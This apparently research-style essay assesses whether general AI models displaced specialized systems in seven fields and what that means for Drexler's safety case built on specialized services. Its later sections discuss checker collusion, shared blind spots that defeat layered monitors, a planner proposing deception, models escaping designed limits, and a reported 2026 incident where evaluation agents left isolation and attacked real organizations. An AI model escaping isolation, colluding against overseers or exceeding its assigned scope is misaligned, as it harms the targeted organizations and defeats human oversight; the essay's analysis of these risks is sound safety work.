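| Machine translation | Dedicated translation models | Language models tuned for translation | Mostly descended specialists | General models led the human rankings in 2024 and 2025 |
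| Finance and medicine | Small models for each task | General models, tuned medical models, services such as OpenEvidence | Open-ended text work partly absorbed, labeling mostly left to descended specialists | In one study, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to three general models |
| Programming and mathematics | Simple code completion, no AI near contest standard | General models with hand-built checkers | Partly absorbed, more than in any other area | Companies such as Cursor still train their own coding models |
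| Tables and time series | Gradient-boosted trees | Boosted trees, though table models lead the benchmarks | Separate specialists | TabPFN-3.5, one network for all tables, tops the main public ranking |
| Recommendation and advertising | Models that rely on hand-made features | Large models trained on each platform's logs | Separate specialists | YouTube's PLUM, which started from Gemini, is in production |
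| Weather forecasting | Physics models | Physics models and learned weather models | Hand-built systems and separate specialists | An ECMWF prototype forecasts without the physics model |
| Self-driving cars | Separate modules and hand-written rules | Large driving networks with safety checks | Separate specialists, with help from a descended one | Waymo trained part of its system using Gemini |

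The seven areas are not a random sample of the work AI does, so the count can't be read as a probability. The count also leaves out jobs that no specialized system did in 2019, such as drafting a letter.

### Two claims, two scores

Sutton's claim that general methods beat hand-built knowledge held clearly in six of the seven cases and partly in the other. In translation, text analysis and tables, learned systems had already beaten hand-built ones by 2019. In the other four areas, the role of hand-written parts shrank after that. OpenAI's o3 reached a gold-medal score without the selection procedure that engineers had designed for its predecessor, Meta replaced hand-made features with records of user actions, and Tesla replaced driving rules with a neural network. Weather is only a partial success because ECMWF's learned model, which beats its physics model on most measures, still starts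 from the physics model's estimate of current weather.

People still write many of the goals, limits and tests, such as Lean's rules and the physical limits in Waymo's safety check.

The strong form of the forecast that general models will displace specialized ones succeeded in none of the seven cases, though the forecast partly succeeded in three. It did much worse than Sutton's claim because most of the surviving specialized systems are themselves learned. Meta's recommender and ECMWF's AIFS, for example, support Sutton's claim but are evidence against the forecast.

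The forecast's premise that one model trained on many tasks outperforms separate ones has more support than the forecast as a whole. In the three text-based areas, general training produced the strongest models or the best starting points. In tabular data, recommendation and weather, broad training helped mainly when it stayed within the field. In driving, nobody has published the comparison that would settle the question.

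### Five explanations

Five properties of a task might explain why general models replaced specialized systems in some areas and not others. The entries below are rough, and every area has exceptions.

| Area | Mostly text? | Public task data? | Tight limit on cost or speed? | Plenty of task data? | Does built-in structure help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Yes | Mostly | For web pages | For major languages | Little |
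| Finance and medicine | Yes | Partly | For bulk records | For some tasks | Little |
| Programming and mathematics | Yes | Mostly | For live editing | Yes | Mainly in checkers |
| Tables and time series | No | Rarely | For card payments | Varies | Somewhat |
| Recommendation | No | No | Yes | Yes | Less than in 2019 |
| Weather | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Driving | No | Mostly not | Yes | For ordinary driving | Somewhat |

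General models do part of the work only in the three areas where the input is mostly text. But those areas also tend to have more public data and looser limits on speed, so we can't tell from seven cases which property matters.

Translation is the worst fit for the explanation that general models displace specialized systems when a task can be written as text. Its input and output are both text, so general models should have absorbed it first. Instead, most new translation systems are specialists that developers made from general models, partly because a small tuned model costs less to run. Tables can also be written as text, but boosted trees still predict from them better than language models do once there are plenty of examples.

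The second explanation, that general models win where the data are public, fits recommendation well, because platforms keep their click logs private. It fails for weather, because no general model forecasts the weather even though anyone can download ECMWF's ERA5 records and several outside companies have trained weather models on them. A general model doesn't benefit from public data that its developers leave out of its training.

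Cost and speed clearly matter in driving and in recommendation, where even the cheapest way of scoring every candidate with a general model would use about half the advertising revenue. They explain loan scoring least well. Suppose a bank describes each loan in 200 tokens and gives a general model 500 past loans with every new application. At GPT-5 nano's launch price of $0.05 per million tokens, reading those roughly 100,000 tokens costs half a cent. A bank could easily afford that, but boosted trees can learn from all of its past loans, and the bank has already validated the trees.

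Richard Ngo's explanation was that general models win where task data are scarce. This fits the cases of neglected languages, new advertisements, small tables and burning vehicles on the road. Programming contradicts it, because general models have taken over more work there than anywhere else, even though public code is abundant and software can check as many practice answers as a model can write. Developers of general models had access to the same code and checkers as developers of specialized systems, so plentiful data protect a specialized system from displacement only if general models haven't also learned from them.

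Finally, specialized systems might survive where designers can build useful assumptions into a model. Recommendation fits this explanation worst of the seven cases. Meta's and Kuaishou's new recommenders rely less on hand-made features than their predecessors, but they are still specialized because of the data they learned from.

The explanation with the fewest exceptions combines training data and running cost. General models take over when their training already covers what the task requires and the operator can afford to run them. Programming meets both conditions, loan scoring meets only the cost condition, and recommendation meets neither. This explanation was easy to fit to seven known cases, so it needs testing on new ones. It suggests, for example, that general models will take over customer-service chat well before they take over fault detection in factory machines.

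### What "The Illusion of Replacement" found

*The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee's August 2026 review, covers 186 papers on nine kinds of data: tables, graphs (networks of linked items), time series, images, chemistry, code, knowledge graphs (networks of facts), point clouds (3D scans) and protein structures. Rezaee asks whether language models can acquire the assumptions that designers build into specialized networks. For example, listing friendships in a different order doesn't change the network they form. A graph neural network is designed to give the same answer for any order, but a language model reads the list in order, so its answer may change.

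Rezaee distinguishes four abilities that researchers often confuse. In the friendship example, they are:

- **Describe:** the model can explain that the order doesn't matter.
- **Preserve:** the text it receives still contains the information needed for the answer.
- **Compute:** its answer really is the same for every order.
- **Learn:** it can pick up this behavior from a realistic amount of data and computation.

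Evidence for one ability isn't evidence for another. Rezaee cites an experiment in which Fatemi and colleagues kept the graph, task and model the same and changed only how the graph was written as text. Accuracy varied by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. When the same group supplied the graph through a separate learned encoder, accuracy was up to 73 points higher than with the text versions.

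Rezaee found that "language-mediated" models, which do the relevant computation by reading text, have not generally replaced specialized ones. Researchers had directly tested whether such models use the structure of graphs, time series and images, and the models failed. Nobody had run an equivalent test for tables, chemistry or code, so the negative finding is weaker there. Language models did compete well under narrower conditions, such as when they had only a few examples or when a maze or map had already been turned into symbols.

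The review also describes three fields in which researchers restored structure that had been left out. Some protein models began with only the sequence of amino acids. SaProt then added tokens that describe the protein's 3D shape, and S-PLM trained its sequence network to agree with a separate network for shapes. Researchers working on tables added a graph component to a language model's descriptions, and chemists reconnected graph-based tools after language models lost track of rings and branches in molecules. Rezaee concludes that specialization had moved to another part of the system. The three fields had no authors or institutions in common, though their researchers may have read the same papers. Rezaee also cites a counterexample from Mittal and colleagues, in which a standard Transformer that generated its answer in steps matched or beat networks with order-independence built in.

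Rezaee worked alone, so only one person screened the papers. In a test, the search found 145 of 169 papers already known to be relevant (85.8%), and the screening rule kept an estimated 94% of eligible papers. Coverage is uneven, with 21 sources on graphs but only one on code. Preprints with no confirmed peer review make up 40% of the papers.

Of the 43 underlying studies that Rezaee rated for bias, 86% did not report enough to compare how much computation each side used, and 88% did not address whether test answers had leaked into the training data. Leaked answers would make language models look better, so this omission casts more doubt on their successes than on their failures. The age of the models casts more doubt on the failures, because some of the direct tests used models as old as GPT-2.

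### Is the review too strict a test?

Rezaee's standard is stricter than the forecast requires. Under it, a model that processes images through a visual encoder does not count as language-mediated, but a company that uses Gemini to sort its photographs is still using a general model. TabPFN does not count either, because it contains no language model. But researchers have also applied it to time series and, with added features, to graphs, so it is more general than most of the systems it competes with.

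Rezaee also requires a language model to reproduce the specialist's structural computation, whereas a company cares about results, price and reliability. For example, SimKGC, a text-based system, beat older methods at filling in missing facts in knowledge graphs. Rezaee discounts this win because SimKGC received written descriptions that the older methods lacked. That objection is fair in a scientific comparison, but a company that had the descriptions would use them.

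The standard is too loose in one respect. The review's strongest example of a text-like approach succeeding is MoLFormer, which learned from 1.1 billion molecules written as strings of characters and beat graph networks on several tests. But MoLFormer handles only molecules, so it counts as a separate specialist under the forecast.

The forecast's strong form fails even by the looser standard of what operators use, because general models still do almost none of the work in four of the seven cases. The review adds little about most of the seven. It covers tables and time series well, but its source on code tests whether models can predict a short program's behavior, not whether they can write a useful program. It doesn't assess translation services, recommendation, weather forecasting or self-driving cars.

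### The dispute over built-in structure

In his undated notes on Sutton's essay, Michael Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid because it combined search with about 8,000 features for judging positions, many of them based on expert knowledge. One feature, which mattered in the second game of the 1997 match, gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by a pawn if that pawn might be able to capture an enemy pawn. Nielsen guesses, without claiming evidence, that a system like AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997.

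Nielsen also quotes two scientists who use machine learning in physics. Kyle Cranmer, a high-energy physicist, said that some problems were nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but became workable once researchers built in the problems' symmetries. His example was lattice field theory, in which physicists calculate how particles interact on a grid of points in space and time. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind added protein folding and simulating molecules. He thought the bitter lesson applied more where people's knowledge was weak or hard to express in mathematics. The seven cases fit this idea fairly well. Hand-built systems have lasted best in weather forecasting, where meteorologists can write equations for how air moves, something nobody can do for a good translation.

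Molecules allow a cleaner test because their symmetry is exact. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, and it turns the forces on its atoms by the same angle. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, explain that an ordinary network, which receives only coordinates, has to learn the same pattern separately in many orientations. Developers can train it on rotated copies, but it learns the symmetry only approximately. They can instead design a network that guarantees the symmetry, but such a network can be slower and harder to build.

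In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Khang Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) compared four network designs on a dataset of 34 million examples. The more fully a design represented the symmetry, the faster its errors fell as computation grew. The advantage of built-in structure therefore grew with scale, the opposite of what one would expect from Sutton's argument.

A second experiment gave Sutton more support. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, trained an unmodified Transformer on atomic coordinates. With a billion parameters, it was about as accurate as a physics-based network trained on the same data with the same amount of computation. In its early layers, the attention weight between two atoms fell roughly with the square of the distance between them, as electrostatic force does, though nobody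 had programmed this rule.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because built-in symmetry could help the designs Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested and still be unnecessary for a large, well-trained Transformer. They found ordinary Transformers unstable to train, so they used a different kind of network for their design without symmetry. They also kept every model small enough for a single processor with 40 gigabytes of memory.

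According to *Zatom-1* (2026), many researchers lost faith in built-in symmetry after AlphaFold 3 succeeded without it. The paper also reports that a version of its own model with the symmetry restored learned faster and scored higher. Adding a little structure can also let a much smaller model perform well. In *A standard transformer and attention with linear biases for molecular conformer generation* (2025), Gurev and Rumbell gave a Transformer information about how many bonds separate each pair of atoms. With 25 million parameters, it beat a 64-million-parameter model that had been the best of those without built-in symmetry. But all of these models are specialized for molecules or materials, so the dispute over symmetry concerns Sutton's lesson more than the forecast.

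In November 2026, just after the scoring window, Teney, Jiang and colleagues extended the question to language models in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*. They replaced the standard activation functions, the simple curves that a network applies to its internal numbers, with two curves learned from a particular kind of text, such as Python code or mathematics questions. They then froze the curves and trained new models with them. The curves contain only 128 numbers in total, yet they improved results on all seven datasets.

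Curves learned from ordinary language also worked well for code, but curves learned from mathematics made models worse at both language and code. Specialization helped more on narrower tasks. The new curves raised accuracy by 1.3% for a model trained on 56 types of mathematics question, and by 3.5% to 7.5% for models trained on a single type.

Such gains may vanish in larger models. Teney and colleagues trained more than 6,000 models, but all had only 40 to 120 million parameters, and the team calls the effect of scale a key open question. On one set of mathematics questions, the benefit didn't shrink between the 4-layer and 12-layer models. The new curves cut the error rate from 13.8% to 13.0% in the 4-layer model and from 11.6% to 10.3% in the 12-layer model. But Cohere's translation model has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study.

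Even if the gains last, they may not keep general models from displacing specialized systems. Teney and colleagues learned the curves from data instead of designing them by hand, which is close to what Sutton recommends. They also hope to combine several kinds of built-in structure in one general model. If that works, general models will get the benefits of specialization too.

### Not yet or not ever

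Sutton writes "ultimately" without giving a deadline, as Nielsen also complains, so a specialized model's survival to 2026 doesn't show that general models will never displace it. To judge whether they eventually will, researchers need to know how the gap between specialized and general models changes as both grow.

Rezaee proposes measuring the general model's error minus the specialist's at each scale, and found no study that had done this for language-mediated models. This difference can be misleading, however, because it can shrink while the ratio of the errors stays the same. Suppose the general model's error is 2*C*^(−0.2) and the specialist's is *C*^(−0.2), where *C* is computation relative to today. A thousandfold increase in computation reduces the errors from 2 and 1 to about 0.50 and 0.25. The difference falls by three quarters, but the general model still has twice the specialist's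 error and always needs 2⁵, or 32, times as much computation to match it.

The ratio of the errors is more useful. A ratio that falls with each generation of models is evidence that the general model will eventually catch up, while one that stays level or rises is evidence that it won't. No finite series can prove that it never will, since a new method could change the trend. If the general model improved slightly faster, with an exponent of −0.25, it would catch up after about a millionfold increase in computation, because 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰. With an exponent of −0.3, the increase needed would be about a thousandfold.

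| Surviving specialist | Comparison to repeat with each generation |
|---|---|
| Small translation models | Errors found by human judges, against an untuned general model with the same running cost |
| Medical services such as OpenEvidence | Errors found by doctors in a blind test, against a general model with the same sources and instructions |
| Small labeling models | Labeling errors, against a general model with the client's full written rules |
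| Fast coding models | Failed edits, against an untuned general model with the same speed and price |
| Boosted trees and other models trained on one table | Errors in predicting next year's defaults or fraud from large tables, against a pretrained table model and a language model |
| Recommenders | Errors in predicting users' actions, against an untuned general model that can search the platform's logs |
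| Learned weather models | Forecast errors, against a general model whose training included ERA5 |
| Physics-based weather models | Forecast errors, against a learned model that uses only raw measurements |
| Driving networks | Planning errors and crashes in simulation, against an untuned general model that meets the car's time limit |

The prediction that general models will eventually displace specialized systems is most plausible for translation, where general models already produce the best output and specialized systems compete mainly on lower cost. But translation companies can also tune each new general model, so their specialized systems improve as general models do. General models could still displace them by becoming so good that tuning is no longer worth paying for.

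In recommendation, the ratio could fall without changing what platforms use, because they may still refuse to share their logs with an outside developer. They could build or license a general model and run it on their own computers, but the model would have to be much cheaper than today's. For weather and driving, nobody has published the comparisons in the table over several generations of models, so the evidence is not yet enough to tell whether general models will eventually displace specialized systems.

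## What the score means for safety built on specialized services

Drexler pictures safe AI as a collection of specialized services. Specialized systems survive in all seven areas, but this supports his argument less than it appears to, because the argument depends on more than systems having narrow jobs, and many of the specialized systems of 2026 come from general models.

### Why Drexler expected services to be safer

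Drexler expected a service's bounded task to limit what it does. A translation system may need a great deal of knowledge about chemistry and history to translate well, but it uses that knowledge only to choose words. He argues that training strengthens this focus because developers reward good translations and penalize wasted computation, so a well-optimized component would have no computation to spare for plans such as world domination.

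Developers can also limit what each system knows. A system can't use or pass on a fact that is missing from both its training data and its inputs unless it can infer that fact, and inference has limits. For example, nobody could reconstruct a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. Drexler also expects skills far from a system's task to be "reliably absent", so a vision system wouldn't prove theorems and a translation system wouldn't steer a vehicle.

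In his model, services also exchange requests and results over channels that people can watch, even if nobody understands the networks at either end. A system that organizes food production would normally call on services for cooking and delivery, but a request to a service that can make neurotoxins should set off an alarm. A single agent with all these abilities could do the same work internally, with no request for people to notice.

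The last safeguard is competition, in which several systems propose answers to a question and others look for faults in them. Drexler answers the usual objection, that very intelligent systems would collude against their users, by arguing that collusion gets harder as the participants become more numerous and more varied in their training, knowledge and goals. It is harder still if they keep no memory of earlier rounds, or if a single honest critic can expose the rest. Under these conditions, adding systems that nobody fully trusts can make the whole arrangement more trustworthy.

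Drexler thought people could use services to do damage or to build a dangerous agent, and that several linked services might begin to behave like an agent nobody had designed. He saw no sharp boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, and he thought someone would probably build AGI unless others prevented it.

### The description and the advice

Drexler says that companies already develop AI as separate products and will likewise automate AI research one step at a time. He argues that a company that can produce a system for any task on demand gains little by packing every ability into one agent. He advises developers to keep working this way deliberately, with limited inputs, varied checkers and a clear separation between the systems that develop AI and the products those systems make. He considers it fortunate that his advice matches current practice, because developers adopt safety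 measures more readily when the measures fit what they already want to do.

The advice could be right even if the description is wrong, but then following it means accepting worse performance. A bank that scores loans with boosted trees loses nothing by following the advice, because the trees are also the standard tool. A firm that had insisted on BloombergGPT in 2023 would have lost a lot, because GPT-4 was far better at answering questions about financial reports.

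### Shah's objection

Shah doubted the description as soon as the report came out in January 2019. He took deep learning to show that training a whole system end to end works better than assembling it from designed parts, wherever developers can do it. End-to-end training had already replaced assembly from parts in computer vision and language processing, and was beginning to do so in robotics. He agreed that services would come first, because structured systems need less computation, but he expected integrated systems to replace them task by task as computation and data grew. He thought a single general agent, once somebody could build one, would outperform a collection of services at most tasks.

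Drexler answered by email, and Shah published parts of the exchange. Drexler thought a general agent only appears simple. In his view, the agent still has to contain everything the services contain, and putting it all in a closed box only hides the complexity.

Shah's disagreement with Drexler was narrower than it first looked and mainly concerned transparency. Shah separated whether a system is modular and transparent from whether an opaque system would pursue long-term goals. He thought it reasonable to expect that integrated systems would still specialize in bounded tasks and would not search widely for long-term plans, although he worried that training might unintentionally produce a planning process inside a system. If Shah was right, systems might still keep to bounded tasks even though the visible channels would disappear.

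The seven cases support Shah on integration within a task, as when Kuaishou merged retrieval and ranking or Waymo began training its driving model end to end. They don't show a single agent beating specialized systems at most tasks, but his prediction that one would applies only once someone can build such an agent.

Waymo's design also suggests that developers can keep some of the transparency. Its network must still output a list of objects and a planned path, which a separate program checks. One of Shah's readers described a similar compromise, in which a language model supports a keyboard corrector, a translator and several text classifiers, and learns from the errors of all of them. Shah accepted that this was possible, but expected the shared representation to become harder for people to read as the services adapted to one another.

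Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, raised a different problem in the same discussion. Suppose someone asks a planning service for a way to cure cancer. The service works for a bounded time and stops, as Drexler requires, but its plan involves deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah replied that the danger then lies in the plan, which people can read before they act on it. Wei Dai pointed out that someone in a hurry could skip that review and connect the planner directly to software that carries out plans. Another reader thought Drexler would want people to divide such a broad goal into narrower ones first. Either way, the people who run the service have to control what happens to its output as well as limit how long it runs.

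### Drexler's reply in 2023

By 2023, GPT-4 could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler reviewed his report that year and wrote that he had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, whereas one general technology now provided many of them. He did not think this refuted his model. He argued that general ability makes specialized roles easier to fill, because a developer can adapt a general model to a role with a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and often gets a cheaper and more reliable product.

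Most new translation systems are general models adapted to a bounded task, which largely fits this reply. Drexler's revised account therefore describes 2026 better than his original one does.

He also conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his earlier argument that combining every ability in one agent would be harder than building services. General agents looked easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to build them. He added that a model able to imitate many kinds of people can imitate a malicious one. He still knew of no good reason to want a single powerful agent. One reader suggested that such an agent could earn money for its owner with almost no supervision, which is worth a lot to the owner whether or not the wider economy needs it.

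The reply preserves less of the original safety argument than it may seem to. In 2019, Drexler could say that a translation system would be able to do little besides translate. A general model assigned the role of translator has many other abilities, and its operator has to rely on that role to keep it from using them.

### Do copies of one model count as many AIs?

Drexler's competing checkers have to be meaningfully separate systems. Matthew Barnett, whose cost arithmetic favored shared general models, credited Drexler in 2023 with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system acting as a unit. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed. He said that those who feared a single powerful agent had always assumed it would copy itself, so the number of copies proved nothing. He added that all copies of GPT-4 had the same memories, largely the same values, and no rival factions.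 Drexler had described an economy of AI products that people could combine like other software, but Kokotajlo thought the field had produced three big laboratories with three big models.

Barnett answered that GPT-4 was still a bounded service and that its copies did not plan together. Different prompts can give copies different aims. He also expected pressure to specialize, as in an economy that divides work among people who could each do many jobs. Kokotajlo accepted that prompts mattered for the time being, but he expected a model's values to come increasingly from its training, partly because companies were trying to make that happen.

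Kokotajlo said things would look more like Drexler's forecast if different companies owned millions of differently tuned versions of the largest models. In 2023, he saw this happening only with smaller models. Translation has since moved somewhat in that direction, with companies in several countries tuning different general models. In programming, a few general models do much of the work, which is closer to what Kokotajlo expected.

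The answer to their dispute depends on the purpose of the count. A thousand copies of a model can do the work of a thousand translators, but as proofreaders they are little better than one if they all overlook the same kind of error. Drexler's argument depends more on the copies' independence than on how much work they can do, because he lists similarity among the participants as a condition that makes collusion easier. In 2023, he suggested that developers could make copies differ through prompts and further training. That should help, but it is hard to say how much independence different prompts give two copies with identical parameters.

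### When a general model absorbs the task

If a general model has taken over a task, its operator can't assume it lacks any particular ability. The operator has to limit the model through its role, meaning what it receives, what it can affect, how long it runs and what it retains afterwards.

For translation, that can be enough. Suppose a program gives the model one document, returns the translation and deletes the session. The model may be able to write software or plan a fraud, but the translated text is the only thing it can affect. It could still mistranslate a contract, accidentally or deliberately, but a second translator could check for that.

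A coding assistant's role is harder to limit because the assistant changes files and runs programs, and it may work for hours with access to a company's other systems. An operator could remove that access, but then the assistant could only suggest code for someone else to try. General models have absorbed more work in programming than in any of the other six areas, so operators there depend most on the role to limit what the assistant does, even though the role is also the broadest.

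In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that general models had gone outside their assigned scope during security evaluations and broken into real organizations' systems. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated OpenAI's case and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although all of them were supposed to be isolated.

Assigning a role to a general model therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will stay within it. Drexler's claim about information and resources is stronger because it concerns limits meant to hold whatever a system attempts, but in these evaluations the limits were faulty. The incidents count against relying on instructions, and they show that even leading developers can fail to build the barriers that would make instructions less important.

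### When specialists share an ancestor

Most new translation systems and many medical models are specialized models built from general ones. Barnett warned in 2023 that a flaw in a general model could carry over to the models developers make from it, and so spread through the economy. He thought this risk was roughly offset because only a few companies can afford to train the most capable general models, and a few companies are easier to control than many.

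Shared flaws are especially damaging to a system of competing checkers. Suppose each checker misses 10% of harmful outputs. If their errors are independent, three checkers will all miss the same harmful output only 0.1³, or 0.1%, of the time. But suppose the checkers are derived from one model, and half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot they all share. That blind spot covers 5% of harmful outputs, and adding more such checkers will not catch them. The table shows the share of harmful outputs that every checker misses, using invented figures.

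| Number of checkers | No shared blind spot | Shared blind spot covers 1% | Shared blind spot covers 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Going from one checker to five cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten thousand if their errors are independent, but only by a factor of two if they share a 5% blind spot. Nearly all of that smaller improvement comes from the second checker. Testing each checker separately would show the same 10% error rate in every column.

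Developers already check systems with related models. Alibaba, for example, used the same model to reward its translator Lumen during training and to judge the result. A model trained on another model's answers, as Nvidia's contest model was, can also inherit that model's habits without sharing any of its parameters. A reader of Barnett's essay sensibly suggested using models from different developers to check each other, but those models have also been trained on much of the same internet text.

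A specialist descended from a general model may also keep abilities that its role doesn't need, because fine-tuning changes a model's behavior without necessarily erasing what it learned before. Cohere's North Small Translate, for example, shares its foundation with the company's general model. Translation tests don't measure what else it could do if someone asked in the right way.

This weakens a defense that Shah offered for CAIS in 2019. A reader had objected that a capable system could easily escape any limits its designers set. Shah replied that, on Drexler's assumptions, a system becomes good at something only through practice, so it would have to try escaping several times before it succeeded, and training would discourage those attempts because they don't help with the task. But a model trained on internet text is exposed to a great deal of material about computer security before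 it is given a narrower job, so it may need much less practice than Shah assumed.

Shrinking the model helps more than fine-tuning alone. Drexler lists distillation among his methods of control because a small model can hold less information. A developer could train a small translator from scratch on only a large model's translations, which would give it little chance to learn programming. It could still copy the large model's translation mistakes. Small models are also cheaper to run, so companies may profit from making the safer choice in this case.

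### When separate specialists persist

Separate specialized systems fit Drexler's original argument best because, as he expected, they lack abilities outside their task. ECMWF's weather model, AIFS, can't write an email, so it needs no instruction against doing so. A bank's boosted trees use only the columns of the table they were trained on.

Specialized services are also easier to test, because their task stays the same. Waymo can compare its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers on the same streets. No similar figure could summarize the safety of a general agent, whose tasks might range from booking a flight to rewriting a database.

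But these specialists mostly forecast the weather, score loans, rank videos and steer cars, and few people want a general agent for those jobs. The demand for general agents is in work that cuts across many tasks, such as running a company (Richard Ngo's example) or carrying out a research project, where separate specialists are rarely used. The survival of specialists in weather forecasting is therefore almost no evidence about whether companies will build general agents to do office work.

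Programming matters most here because Drexler's system depends on it. His services are comprehensive only because they include developing new services, and much of that work is writing and testing software. If general models do that work, the most powerful service in his system comes from the kind of model he hoped to make unnecessary. The new services could still be narrow, and people could still test them before use, but safety would depend heavily on whether people could trust the general model that built them.

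A narrow task doesn't guarantee a harmless result either. Drexler warned in 2019 about services that please the people they harm, and recommendation systems are the obvious candidates. Kuaishou's OneRec stayed within its task when it recommended more clips from content farms. The fault lay in the goal people had chosen, and a badly chosen goal can do a lot of harm in a system that reaches hundreds of millions of users.

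### Aguirre's case for tools

If companies won't keep AI specialized voluntarily, governments could require them to. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, proposes something close to this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He defines AGI as AI that combines autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling a broad range of tasks) and intelligence (competence at those tasks). He would stop companies from building systems that have all three at or above the level of the best humans, and have them build "Tool AI" instead.

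A tool in this sense may have one or two of the properties, so Aguirre does not oppose general models as such. The table applies his scheme to systems from the seven cases, but the ratings are rough and not his.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence at its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | Low | Low | High |
| A Waymo car | High | Low | High |
| A general model that translates one document | Low | High | High |
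| A general model that works alone on a large program | High | High | High |

Only the last system is near the limit Aguirre proposes. Weather services, platforms, banks, carmakers and people who use a general model as a translator could carry on much as they do now. The score therefore suggests that his proposal would sacrifice little in most of the seven areas. The losses would be in programming and in the office and research work that companies hope to hand over to agents.

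To enforce the line, he proposes that governments measure the computation used to train and run AI systems and set hard caps on both, backed by security features in the chips. He thinks governments could check compliance because only a handful of companies make the specialized chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would also be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence, while developers of more limited systems would get some protection from that liability.

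Drexler saw no compelling reason to build general agents when services could deliver the same value, but Aguirre thinks companies are racing to build them because replacing human workers could win them a large part of the world's $100 trillion of yearly output. If Drexler is right, companies would lose little by accepting Aguirre's limits, which are perhaps unnecessary. The limits would be necessary if Aguirre is right, but companies would resist them strongly.

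The proposal is most vulnerable on autonomy, because it is the easiest of the three properties to add. The last two rows of the table could describe the same model. A programmer can turn a general model that answers single requests into an agent by writing software that feeds its answers back to it and lets it act on them. Kokotajlo said in 2023 that companies were selling language models as services mainly for business reasons and that nothing in the models themselves required it. A law that forbids such agents but allows highly capable general tools therefore still allows almost everything needed to build them.

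Caps on computation would help with this, since they limit how capable the underlying model can become and how fast it can run. But a cap applies to the amount of computation regardless of its purpose, so a strict one might stop Meta's large advertising model while allowing a smaller general agent that worries Aguirre more. Regulators could exempt specialized systems, and Aguirre does want lighter rules for them. Regulators would then have to decide which systems count as specialized, and descended specialists make that difficult. Strict liability avoids part of the problem, because a company that turned a tool into an agent would have to pay for the damage, but it does less about harm too large for any company to pay for.

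### Reinforcement learning as a service

*RL-as-a-Service will outcompete AGI companies (and that's good)*, a 2025 essay, makes the more optimistic argument that the market will favor specialized systems without any new law. It compares two strategies for an AI company. One is to build a general system that can do everything. The other is to take one problem at a time, collect data and tests for it, and train a language model with reinforcement learning (RL) until it performs well. The essay calls the second strategy a version of CAIS.

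It gives several reasons this strategy should win. Training on a task's own data works reliably, whereas skill in one field carries over only partly to others. A specialized model is probably cheaper to run. A private dataset is harder to copy than a clever training method, which employees can take to a competitor. And a model trained for a defined task is less likely to develop aims of its own, so customers take on less risk.

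Some of this fits the seven cases. Small translators compete on cost, and Stripe's payment records protect its fraud detector from rivals. The claim about limited transfer has held up less well. The essay's example was that great progress on the mathematics olympiad had not produced similar gains elsewhere, but OpenAI later used its mathematics model as one of the general models behind its success at the 2025 programming olympiad.

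One reader claimed in reply that large language models don't get worse at one task when they learn another. If so, a general AI company can buy the same task data that a specialized company uses, add it to its own training and sell a model that does the task equally well and everything else better. General AI companies already spend billions of dollars on computing hardware, so they can afford the data, or the firm that owns it if the data isn't for sale. Only the smallest models would gain from specialization, because they don't have room to be good at everything.

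The reply is slightly overstated. Cohere's translation model, which is large, beat the general model built on the same foundation. But the comparison doesn't show how well the general model would have translated if Cohere had trained it on all the translation data too. OpenAI did something similar with programming when it stopped making separate coding models, and its general models kept improving.

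The large laboratories show signs of moving into this business themselves. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry newsletter, write that the laboratories are focusing on using more computation for reinforcement learning. *Rethinking RL as a Service* argues that ordinary businesses probably won't pay for the service at all, because they get a better return from writing good prompts, giving a model the right documents and designing the software around it. Businesses that use those methods end up with a general model in a narrow role.

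In the discussion reproduced with *RL-as-a-Service will outcompete AGI companies (and that's good)*, its author conceded part of this. They expected the big AI companies to dominate programming and thought general models were already good enough at writing marketing copy. That left tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge and long trial and error, such as controlling robots in a particular factory or filling out a company's own forms. A general model might get 90% of the forms right, and further training might raise that to 99%. For a company with 10,000 forms a month, this would cut the faulty ones from 1,000 to 100.

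Other readers doubted that work divides into tasks so neatly. If one company trains a robot plumber and another trains a robot electrician, neither robot may be able to help a customer who gets a shock from the kitchen tap. An engineer quoted in the discussion had found that a problem with a laser was sometimes best solved by changing an algorithm, which required one person to understand both. Drexler's answer would be to add a service that coordinates the specialists. But the coordinator needs to know a good deal about both trades to recognize that the tap is an electrical problem, and a general model is the obvious candidate for that job.

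The essay's safety claim is also weaker than its business case. Its method starts from a language model, so its products would be specialists descended from that model, with whatever flaws and spare abilities they inherit. Firms that sell this training would need a supply of better general models, which the large laboratories would either sell or release for free. The firms' success could therefore increase demand for general models, even though the essay expresses the hope that it will delay AGI.
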